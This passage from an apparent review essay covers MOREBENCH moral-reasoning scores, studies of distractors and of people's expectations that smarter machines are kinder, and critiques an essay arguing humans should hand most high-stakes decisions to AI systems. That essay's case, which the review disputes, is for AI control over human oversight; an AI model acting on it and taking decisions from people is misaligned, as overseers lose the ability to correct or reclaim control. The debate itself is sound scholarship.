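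*MOREBENCH* (2025) relies less on untrained judges by having experts write down in advance what a good answer should contain. Fifty-three people trained in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas, with at least 20 for each. They weighted each criterion from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential. Another AI model then checked which criteria 14 models met in the reasoning they wrote before giving their final answers. These models, all from 2025, included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.

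| What the criteria covered | Average share met | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 53% | 32% | 69% |
| Reasoning clearly | 54% | 32% | 71% |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 48% | 27% | 65% |
| Giving helpful guidance | 50% | 27% | 71% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81% | 72% | 86% |

In a dilemma about using AI for mental health care, Gemini 2.5 Flash's response did not account for the patients. However, the models were much better at avoiding harmful advice, which companies train them to do.

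Scores on the test had almost no correlation with scores in mathematics, programming or general knowledge, with correlations ranging from −0.25 to 0.22. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did very well in mathematics and programming competitions, had the lowest score for identifying what mattered. These results are evidence against the idea that a system which solves hard problems will automatically see what is morally important. But with so few models, the study could easily have missed a moderately strong correlation. The test also rewards writing out the reasoning. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they spelled out steps that the larger ones took silently, and for several companies' models the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning. Even philosophers who tried to write excellent answers of about 500 words averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 on the test's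 overall score, where 1 is perfect.

Two papers reach different conclusions about how irrelevant material affects models. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding morally irrelevant text or pictures to a case could shift models' judgements by more than 30%, and that unpleasant material was especially likely to make the judgements worse. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) gives "a more optimistic picture". It compares the features that a model picks out in a case before and after the researchers add irrelevant details or an unrelated earlier conversation. The model passes if the two lists have nearly the same meaning.

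Both results could be right, because a model might list the same relevant facts each time and still let a gloomy picture affect its verdict. Stable lists are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a system that never noticed A's sister would produce the same list with or without distractions. To catch the omission, somebody has to know that the sister matters and check whether she is on the list. But stability does rule out one kind of error, and researchers can test for stability without agreeing on the right answer.

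Models improve quickly, so tests of GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet are weak evidence about what later systems can notice. These experiments leave open whether machines can learn to find what matters. That ability needs its own tests, because success at mathematics or tidy moral puzzles doesn't establish it.

### Expecting clever machines to care

People seem inclined to skip those tests. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants on whether people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. In the last study, 365 British adults read that either an AI system called OmegaAI or a man called Tom had suddenly gone from very low to superhuman intelligence. The researchers told them that intelligence meant only skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals were. The participants then used sliders to show how much they expected other qualities to change.

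Participants expected OmegaAI to get better at understanding moral norms and predicting the moral effects of its actions. This is a reasonable guess as far as predicting and noticing go. But they also expected it to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. The average expected rise in this moral motivation was 0.92 standard deviations, not far below the 1.25 for moral understanding. They expected much the same of Tom. In an earlier study that measured ratings before and after the change, the rise in motivation was larger for the AI than for the man.

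These answers may be less confused than they look. Something with almost no intelligence can hardly have motives, so a large rise in intelligence might make concern for others possible without making it likely. Participants may also have had today's chatbots in mind, which companies train to be polite and helpful. Myers and Everett accept that the inference from intelligence to kindness may be roughly correct about current systems, but for the wrong reason. If people think kindness comes from intelligence and not from training, they will keep trusting clever systems when a company cuts back on it. But participants expected the more intelligent OmegaAI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

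The studies show only what people expect, which may be wrong. Evidence about whether a system cares would have to come from what it does when it could do something else without consequences, or from an understanding of how it works inside. Snoswell and colleagues say language models' moral understanding is currently far better than their moral behaviour. They see this as an opportunity, because developers can use a model's ability to judge good behaviour to train it to behave better.

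### The case for handing decisions over

If developers succeed, perhaps people should let AI systems make the decisions. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and change their values in response to good arguments. The essay is a personal guest post by a pseudonymous utilitarian writer, published by the research organisation Forethought.

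The argument doesn't assume that intelligence is enough, because Bentham's Bulldog thinks developers can build virtue into AI systems on purpose, whereas evolution gave people only a limited amount. Such systems could also be far better than people at difficult factual questions, and fast enough to deal with crises that leave no time for a committee. Almost every past society did things that now seem monstrous, such as torturing prisoners or oppressing people because of their race or religion, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. One such error may be our neglect of wild animals, which suffer in vast numbers, though most people have never considered whether this matters. Future societies might similarly neglect conscious computer systems, if these turn out to be possible.

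Before handing over most decisions, Bentham's Bulldog would require six things:

- **Alignment:** strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, from their behaviour when they could misbehave or from examining how they work.
- **Philosophical ability:** a real interest in moral truth and a willingness to hold unpopular views, which surveys of professional philosophers could help to assess.
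- **Openness to change:** no wish to fix their present values permanently.
- **Coherence:** stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which the author thinks current systems lack.
- **Intelligence:** enough ability for the decisions in question, and an enormous advantage over people before they make most decisions.
- **A record:** good decisions where less is at stake, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make the important decisions with AI advice.

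If a system met all six conditions, the hospital would have a hard time justifying a refusal to use it, because patients would die so that the surgeons could decide for themselves. Bentham's Bulldog also argues against keeping AI as an adviser, since an amateur with a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, would only make his play worse. And people often ignore moral advice even when they believe it. Many who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it, so they would probably ignore an AI system that told them to make great sacrifices for wild animals.

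The comparison with chess overlooks the main difficulty, which is checking whether a system's moral verdicts are right. Carlsen's opponents can tell that he is better than they are because he beats them, but nobody can check a moral verdict that way. Running a company successfully is not much of a test either, because profits don't show whether the company treated people as it should. Philosophers could judge whether a system reasons well about questions they understand. But the case for handing over decisions is strongest where the system would reach conclusions that people reject, and philosophers' approval is least likely and least informative in those cases. A system that has discovered a moral truth and one that has made a subtle mistake might both give them a long argument for a conclusion they find appalling.

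People can sometimes recognise a good argument that they couldn't have found, as they do with mathematical proofs, and a system with a long record of such arguments would deserve some trust on questions they can't answer themselves. It is harder to say how far that trust should extend. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that once people have some assurance of a system's philosophical ability, they can ask it whether its conclusions are objectively true or merely ones it favours. But asking can't provide that assurance, and it runs into the same regress that faces models of reflection. Human stubbornness would block good advice about animals, but it would also block bad advice, so people have a reason to stay stubborn until they can tell the two apart.

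Another worry is that the systems might arrive at values that people find alien. Bentham's Bulldog replies that values will change greatly over the centuries anyway, unless somebody fixes them permanently, which would be worse. The essay also proposes a deal in which people keep control of Earth and its surroundings and AI systems decide what happens in distant space. The systems should follow objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise find a compromise between the views that people would reach after ideal reflection, perhaps through a moral parliament. But somebody would still have to choose the procedure for that reflection.

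Handing over decisions would also take power from the people they affect. Bentham's Bulldog points out that citizens already let elected representatives decide for them, and that digital minds might one day outnumber people so much that ignoring their interests would be a far worse exclusion. Yet voters can remove a representative who governs badly. The essay partly accepts this objection and recommends a legal process for people to take back control if the handover came early. It also suggests requiring AI systems from several companies to agree on important plans, so that no company could use its own system to seize power. Agreement would be less reassuring if the companies had trained their systems on much the same writing, since the systems might then share blind spots.

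Bentham's Bulldog denies that keeping people in charge while they decide is clearly safer, because people have also kept harmful institutions going for centuries. They have, and waiting could do great harm if AI systems really were wiser. But people who are still in charge can hand over power later, whereas people who have handed it to a far more capable system can take it back only if the system lets them. The legal process for reversing a handover would therefore work only if the system cared about people's right to use it, which no level of intelligence guarantees.
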